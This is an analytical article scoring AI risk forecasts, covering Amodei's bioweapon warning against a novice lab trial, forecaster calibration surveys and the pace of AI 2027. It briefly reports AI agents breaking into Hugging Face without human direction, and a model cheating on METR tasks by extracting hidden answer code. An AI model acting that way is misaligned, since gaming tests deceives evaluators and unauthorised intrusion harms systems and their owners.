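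Amodei himself was the first to leave out the condition about guardrails. Near the start of his written testimony, he refers to "extraordinarily grave threats" over the next two to three years without mentioning it. The spoken passage that Fox News quoted also omits it, and ends with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* then reported his fear that this could happen "in as little as two years", which gives only the early end of his two-to-three-year range.

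Outsiders could not check the research behind the warning. Amodei described it at what he called "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how to make a weapon, but it means that other people have to supply the evidence for or against his warning.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence comes from a trial that was under way when the two-year deadline passed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without instruction in four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025, on tasks modelled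 on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories routinely use.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI enabled novices to complete all three tasks, but it was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

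The partial results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

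The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often gave people incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Such details are close to the "missing pieces" in Amodei's testimony. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI fell in the group that had access to it and rose in the group that did not.

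The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. This is close to the condition in Amodei's forecast, which assumed a world without guardrails. That forecast would be hard to judge from products on sale, because Anthropic had already added safeguards to its public model by the time he testified. The trial shows roughly what mid-2025 models could do for novices without safety classifiers.

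The trial can't show how much the models could help every user. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they were beginners who could work only during the sessions, and a skilled group might get much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also can't test the three-year deadline, because the models of July 2026 didn't exist when it was run.

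The developers were less sure that their models were harmless. The forecasting post *AI and biological risk* describes the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude 4 and GPT-5 as the most thorough public evaluations of this danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 in August, without definitive evidence that the model was that capable. Both decisions came within three months of Amodei's two-year mark. They show that he was right to take the possibility seriously, but saying that a model might have this ability is a much weaker claim than saying that it can "fill in all the missing pieces".

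Novices still lacked the capability after two years. Nobody has shown whether they had it after three, or whether skilled people had it sooner. Amodei's warning as a whole is too vague to settle, because "substantial risk" could mean a 20% chance, which would fit either result. The evidence so far suggests that his earlier date was too early.

### Too slow on the exam, too fast at the bench

Amodei wasn't alone in expecting AI to help more in the laboratory than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the actual results, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong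 record of accurate forecasts, predicted 8% and 16%.

Experts, by contrast, had underestimated how soon AI would have the relevant knowledge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. People who judged AI by its test results had good reason to be alarmed, and an extrapolation like Amodei's would have predicted those results more accurately than the experts did. The extrapolation failed when novices had to use the answers to produce living cells and intact DNA.

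The forecasts of actual harm are harder to reconcile. In the first survey, the median expert thought that an AI system passing the troubleshooting test would multiply the yearly risk of a large epidemic by five, to 1.5%. AI had passed the test by the time Parry and colleagues asked their group about a very similar event in 2028, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the group learned the trial's results. These were different panels, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But it is a reason not to report the higher risk in a conditional forecast as what experts now believe just because the condition has been met.

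The difference between capability and harm also matters for a warning from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In 2025 he wrote that AI capabilities able to cause a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. In her yearly evaluation, Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, marked this "Likely false" because she saw no strong indication that it was true. "Too vague to settle" seems fairer, because two leading developers had said during the year that they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability in their own models, and a capability can exist without causing an incident.

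### The harm that came out of order

Some harm did occur by 2026, but not the kind Amodei had put first. He divided AI risks into three groups: short-term ones such as misinformation and bias, medium-term ones that would come in two to three years, and long-term ones without a date. The medium-term risks came from people misusing AI, above all in biology but also in computer security. The long-term risks included trouble controlling AI systems that act on their own.

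OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, just as Amodei's three years were ending. No human attacker had directed them to do it. This failure of control, the kind of problem Amodei had described as distant and abstract, came before any known large-scale biological attack using AI. It was far less serious than the threat to humanity at the extreme end of his long-term risks.

Musk came closer to describing the break-in when he wrote about AI escaping into the internet. If the break-in counts as his "something seriously dangerous", it came 20 months after the latest date he gave, and the agents weren't the superintelligences he had in mind. Clifford also mentioned large-scale cyberattacks, but as something people could already do with AI in 2023. None of the three forecast this kind of harm for 2026. The AI propaganda in Kokotajlo's 2021 story, by contrast, was a predicted harm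 that did not arrive on time.

### Does the "few failures" finding hold up?

| Warning | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology that could destroy the planet | 1999 | 2010 | Unmet, but not about AI |
| Yudkowsky: his institute's AI will surpass humans | 2001 | 2020 | Unmet, but a hope and not a warning |
| Musk: "something seriously dangerous" | 2014 | 2019, or 2024 at most | Unmet if he meant superintelligence; otherwise too vague to settle |
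| Clifford: AI capable of advances that "kill many humans" | June 2023 | June 2025 | Too vague to settle |
| Amodei: AI able to supply every missing step for a biological attack | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Unmet for novices after two years; too vague to settle overall |
| Yudkowsky: the time humanity has left | 2024 | 2026 to 2034 | Still open |
| Brundage: AI able to cause hundreds of deaths or billions in damage | 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague to settle |

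The forum writer's finding narrowly holds after these cases are considered. Musk's comment comes closest to a specific, failed prediction of AI disaster from a prominent person, and its last deadline had passed shortly before the writer published. Whether it counts depends on how specific a prediction has to be. Yudkowsky made the two predictions that definitely failed, but neither was a warning about AI.

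This is a poor defence of the people who gave the warnings, though, because none of the seven came with a numerical probability, and three were worded too loosely for any outcome by their deadlines to settle them. Critics could fairly say that many of the warnings could not have been proved wrong, but they are wrong to say that AI safety researchers have a long record of failed doomsday dates. The seven warnings were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

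### Wrong, early or prevented

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or early, or it may have led people to prevent the disaster. The standard example is the year-2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments spent billions on repairs, the United Nations ran a centre to track each country's progress, and Russia and the United States worked together to keep faults in their early-warning systems from triggering a nuclear launch. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

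The Y2K fault was real, and engineers could confirm it before the date by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. It's harder to say how much damage the repairs prevented. Sceptics point out that some countries that prepared far less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. It's likely that the repairs prevented many failures and that the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated.

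The date of a warning also matters. Someone who called for Y2K repairs in 1993 can claim some credit for the quiet New Year. By December 1999, programmers had been working on the problem for more than a decade and governments were fairly confident of success. Anyone still predicting collapse then was wrong, because they should have taken the repairs into account.

"We prevented it" therefore needs evidence. The claim is most convincing when the forecaster said beforehand what would avert the disaster, people then did it in time, and somebody can show what would have happened otherwise. Amodei named guardrails as the condition in his written warning, and companies built them. The laboratory trial is the nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward, and it counts against prevention as the reason no disaster happened in 2025. With the filters off, 73 of the 77 novices still failed to complete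 the core tasks, so the filters can't have been the main thing stopping people like them from making a virus, though they may have been for skilled attackers.

Musk can't claim prevention for 2019 or 2024. Nobody contained a dangerous superintelligence, because nobody had built one.

Saying that a prediction was merely early is the easiest excuse to abuse, because a forecaster who sets no deadline can keep saying it indefinitely. The forum writer did set one, writing that it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, which means by early 2035. Amodei's warning could be tested much sooner if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect about 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks in such a repeat. If they are right, the three-year date was too early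 for novices as well.

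## Scoring many forecasts together: how well calibrated they were

Checking famous predictions one at a time can't show how accurate AI forecasters usually are. A fair test uses a set of questions chosen before anyone knows the answers, and it scores every forecast. Enough of the questions must resolve that one fluke can't decide the score. The test also needs a baseline for the forecasts to beat, usually "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue", neither of which requires any knowledge of AI.

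### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most respondents heard about the survey on X or through the AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of it leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%. The survey is therefore a good test of people who believe in short timelines, but it doesn't reliably show what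 AI researchers in general would have said.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
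| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two benchmarks have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which did much better on both, while the survey was open.

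The benchmark forecasts were good. All five medians were closer to the results than a forecast of no change would have been, although the margin on SWE-bench Verified was small if o3's score is the starting point (the median missed by 7 points, and "no change" would have missed by 9). The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, so part of the error was in predicting how companies behave rather than what AI can do.

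The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, and the overall median fell between them. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period.

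Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI's counts for the five benchmarks add up to 557 of 684 ranges that contained the result. That is 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. The figure was only 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. These percentages are less reliable than the hundreds of ranges suggest, because there were only seven outcomes, and one surprising Cybench score makes everyone's range on that question wrong at once. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

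### Did short timelines help?

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well at forecasting the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland notes that the respondents had a median of 2030 for human-level AI and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. However, people with later dates were about right too. Epoch AI did find that the group with earlier dates forecast higher benchmark scores, so the two groups disagreed about 2025. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a late date if they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what human-level AI would need. A year of benchmark scores can't settle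 whether they are right. Epoch AI sees this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

The AI Futures Project's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. He and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. These rankings cover only staff who agreed to be named, so anyone who did badly could have stayed anonymous. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he was deciding how the questions resolved.

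### A Brier score from three questions

The survey also had four yes-or-no questions about danger. OpenAI rates its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. OpenAI dropped one of the four categories, persuasion, in April, so that question (median 40%) is void. The other three ratings all rose:

| Risk area | Change | Median forecast | Squared gap |
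|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | 0.35² = 0.1225 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.7725, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.2575. Forecasting 50% all three times would have scored 0.25, so the median forecasts did slightly worse.

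This poor score is only weak evidence of bad calibration, because it covers just three questions. If the weapons rating had stayed at medium, the score would have been 0.124, less than half what it was. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly the right probabilities, the expected score would have been 0.226, because outcomes that uncertain can't be predicted very well. All three ratings would then have risen about 12% of the time if the questions were independent. They weren't, because OpenAI decides all three ratings, and a change in its attitude to caution could move them together. This makes the three outcomes closer to one observation about the company.

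The weapons question also shows that a rating can differ from the danger it is supposed to measure. OpenAI's "high" rating meant that a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Many respondents doubted that AI would do either. Epoch AI says they were wrong about the second, since GPT-5.2 seems to have done it. But OpenAI had already given GPT-5 the rating in August as a precaution, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices from models of that period. Someone who expected AI to give novices little real help in the laboratory may have been right and still lost 0.49 on the question.

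### Experts and superforecasters were too slow

The AI Digest's respondents were unusually keen followers of AI. Other groups underestimated it by much more.

In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 people answered 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and others were superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to four results that AI achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

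| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to one. But all four followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so the true figure is far lower.

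Across all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

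Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. As individuals, they failed to beat either a forecast of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The group medians were much more accurate than the typical individual, and there is weak evidence that they beat "no change", but they didn't beat the trend. The choice of questions somewhat favoured these baselines, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly. AI benchmarks were the exception, since "no change" would have been a very poor forecast for them.

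*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier test with much the same result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores. The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

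The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them how AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them, and that the best earlier models had already solved three between them, though only one each. The 2026 forecast was therefore off by only about three problems, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

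The panel's forecasts were closer in spring 2026, but again looked too low. Members forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

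The superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts have. In 2022 they were the more sceptical group, but they now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the argument over how good they are shows why forecasters must answer the same questions to be compared fairly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, and its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the institute can no longer statistically distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection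 is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Is 0.207 a bad score?

Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from thousands of users, has a longer record on AI than any of these surveys, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that record. A critic calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for the crowd's yes-or-no AI forecasts and called this "near chance". Metaculus (2023) replied that May with an analysis of all 64 yes-or-no AI questions, on which the crowd scored 0.207. A second way of combining the forecasts, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

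Whether 0.207 is any good depends on how uncertain the questions were. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of *p*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever faces questions near 50% will therefore look no better than chance. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions on the assumption that the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier check, found a score of 0.2027 where perfect calibration would have given an expected 0.2032.

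So the crowd's probabilities were roughly well calibrated, but they were too tentative to be more than somewhat useful for predicting which AI events would happen. Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts, and a commenter who asked for the data pointed out the conflict of interest.

Many AI questions ask for a number or a date, which a Brier score can't handle directly. Metaculus scores these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats one question as a long series of yes-or-no questions. For a benchmark, these would be whether the result will be at most 1%, at most 2%, and so on, and CRPS is the average of their Brier scores. If the possible answers run from 0 to 1, *F*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability that the answer is at most *x*, and *o* is the actual outcome, then

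$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

where the bold **1** stands for 1 when the outcome is at most *x* and 0 when it isn't. Suppose an AI system gets 80% on a benchmark. Somebody who was certain of 75% scores 0.05, and somebody who was certain of 50% scores 0.30. A third person who knew nothing and spread their probability evenly from 0% to 100% scores about 0.17, which is better than being certain of 50%.

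On 88 questions of this kind, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for an even spread. The crowd's advantage was much clearer than on the yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus calculated that luck would produce it less than once in a thousand times. However, an even spread is a weak baseline because it uses no information about the current value or the trend.

### Hit rates without probabilities

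The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months at the end of each edition and publicly marks them a year later. Of the 69 marked since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count half, and 67% if partial hits count in full.

The forecasters argue that their hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because they pick events that are unlikely to happen in any given year. That's reasonable, but nobody can test it, because their predictions have no probabilities. A 48% hit rate suggests slight overconfidence if each prediction meant "more likely than not", but too much caution if each meant "about 30% likely", so we can't tell from it how well calibrated they were.

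The State of AI Report describes timing as its most common fault. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was marked a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training one model, which was also a miss after a year but later came true. Both would count as "met late", which is a failure for anyone who relied on the date, but a much smaller one than being wrong about the direction.

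Their latest results are their weakest, counting only full hits. Of ten predictions they made in 2025, two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses. They decide themselves what counts as partly right, and suggest readers be suspicious of those marks.

### Overconfidence before anything resolves

Forecasts can show that people are overconfident before any question has an answer. Late in 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about the share of human entrants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow, and so far apart, that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*).

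In February 2025, Carlini considered it too early to score the answers, but his finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on the results. On average, 90% of 90% ranges should contain the result, and here at least half were certain to miss it. Respondents could have avoided this by giving wider ranges, even "between 0% and 100%". One question would be weak evidence, but Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question, among both people who expected AGI soon and people who thought AI was a fad.

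The AI Digest's respondents did much better with their ranges than Carlini's readers, at least on benchmarks. They were forecasting only one year ahead, rather than two to six, and could start from recent scores. Carlini's readers also all had to give a range.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used disagreement in a similar way. They reduced each of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made since 1950, to a single year. Predictions 50 years apart were common even among experts, so many experts had to be wrong by decades no matter when AI arrived. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two old jokes about the field. The first is that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, fit the data better. Of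 the 62 expert predictions, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Their explanation is that people become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever learned that. This is a strong reason to ask forecasters about the next year or two, even if you care about the distant event.

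The study can't support a precise failure rate. Fifteen failed predictions are very few for comparing patterns, and Armstrong had to choose a single date for people who had given vague ranges. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who had answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Ninety-five predictions from so few groups contain far fewer than 95 independent opinions. The habit of predicting AI about 20 years ahead has also weakened. Half of the AI Digest's respondents chose dates about five years away, so their forecasts can be checked fairly soon.

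### Benchmarks, money, public reaction and harm

Pooling all AI questions can hide errors that cancel out. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, found no overall bias in forecasts on the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. But its breakdown by subject showed that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The crowd had also slightly overestimated economic measures, though chance could explain that error. Some of these questions have little to do with AI progress. One set was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and six-month paper counts may depend on conference deadlines.

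From Steinhardt's first contest in 2021 to the expert panel of 2026, very different groups of forecasters usually underestimated benchmark progress when they missed. The AI Digest's respondents had the smallest errors, but their forecasts were still too low on four of five benchmarks, though two of those misses were trivial. This record offers little reason to lower an expert's forecast of next year's benchmark scores because it sounds too high, and no reason to raise a forecast from someone who already expects very fast progress, as the SWE-bench Verified results showed.

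Forecasts about money have been both too low and too high. The AI Digest's respondents expected revenue of $16 billion, but the companies' annualised revenue reached $30.4 billion. Respondents had been shown a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. The State of AI Report has often made the opposite mistake, predicting takeovers and mergers that never happened. In an analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, which counted partial hits as half, it scored 75% on what the industry would do and 38% on investment, though the investment figure rests on four predictions. Takeovers may be harder to predict than sales because they depend on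 a few people agreeing by a date rather than on many customers.

There is only one result on public reaction, and respondents would have done far better by predicting no change. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Some respondents who predicted more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a small round number, which can easily be three times too high when the true value is below 1%. It also suggests that people who work on a technology overrate how much everyone else thinks about it.

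Epoch AI largely agrees with Patel's remark that AI has become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expected. The revenue figures fit poorly with the claim about usefulness.

There is almost nothing to score for harm. OpenAI's ratings describe what a model might enable, and the company can raise one without anybody being hurt. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, many of the resolved questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen, and a low probability was enough to score well on those. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate forecasters on the short-term questions included both optimists and pessimists about the long-term ones. More of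 the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

The AI Digest survey will provide another year of results sooner. Its 2026 edition again has questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It closed to entries on 25 January, and nobody can score it fully until the year is over.

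## Measuring how far reality lags or leads a dated scenario

Readers can start grading *AI 2027* before the end of 2027 because the scenario also gives figures for 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), AI Futures Project compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace.

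The 65% is a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed that the scenario depicted. The simplest way to work one out is to choose a level that both the story and reality reached, count the months each took from publication in April 2025, and divide:

$$m = \frac{\text{months the scenario took}}{\text{months reality took}}$$

A multiplier of 1 means reality is keeping pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the multiplier on this measure is 2/6, or about 0.33. If investors had agreed on the same price in August, it would have been 0.5. Over so few months, the timing of one deal can change the multiplier a lot.

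If reality hasn't yet reached a predicted level, you can compare the actual change with the predicted change. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or about 19%. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

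### Averaging 15 predictions

The AI Futures Project graded 15 quantitative predictions. When it weighted categories of predictions equally, reality moved at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the type of average. When it counted each prediction separately, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven all score 100% and the other eight, spread over four more categories, all score 50%. The mean of the 15 predictions is then 73%, but the mean of the five categories is 60%. The group preferred the category figures because it can track AI's abilities directly, and most of its uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce. That is a good reason for someone who wants to know when AI will be able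 to do research, though someone planning power stations for data centres would reasonably give computing power more weight.

One lagging category is how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The group scored this as behind pace mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. The lag therefore came largely from correcting the starting point, but in the average it looks the same as slow progress.

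The evidence on this speed-up is also poor. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed. A reader of the grading pointed out that almost all the evidence except METR's trial is self-reported, and that individual reports for Claude Opus 4.6 gave speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%.

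### The time horizon and two versions of a curve

The grade that depends most on the choice of yardstick is for METR's time horizon. To find a system's horizon, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is that length and *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, the curve can be written as

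$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*, so a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists the 50% horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The horizon rose to four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

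*AI 2027* published a curve for the 80% horizon, but the graph first shared contained an error. The same measurements of real AI systems put progress at 0.66 times the scenario's pace when compared with that curve, and at 1.04 times when compared with a corrected curve, a typical one among the simulations in which AI takes over coding in March 2027.

The score of 0.66 is the fair one for judging what the group told the public in April 2025, because it uses the curve readers saw. The corrected curve is better for updating the forecast, because it shows what the group's model implied. The group published both scores, so readers can choose between them.

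The measurements have since become harder to make. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how runs in which the model cheated were scored. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but a failing score may hide an ability it has.

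Nobody knows how long the horizon must be before AI can take over a company's coding. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that perhaps no finite length would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, subtract one (because a speed-up of 1 means no help), and work out how quickly the remainder doubles.

### From pace to dates

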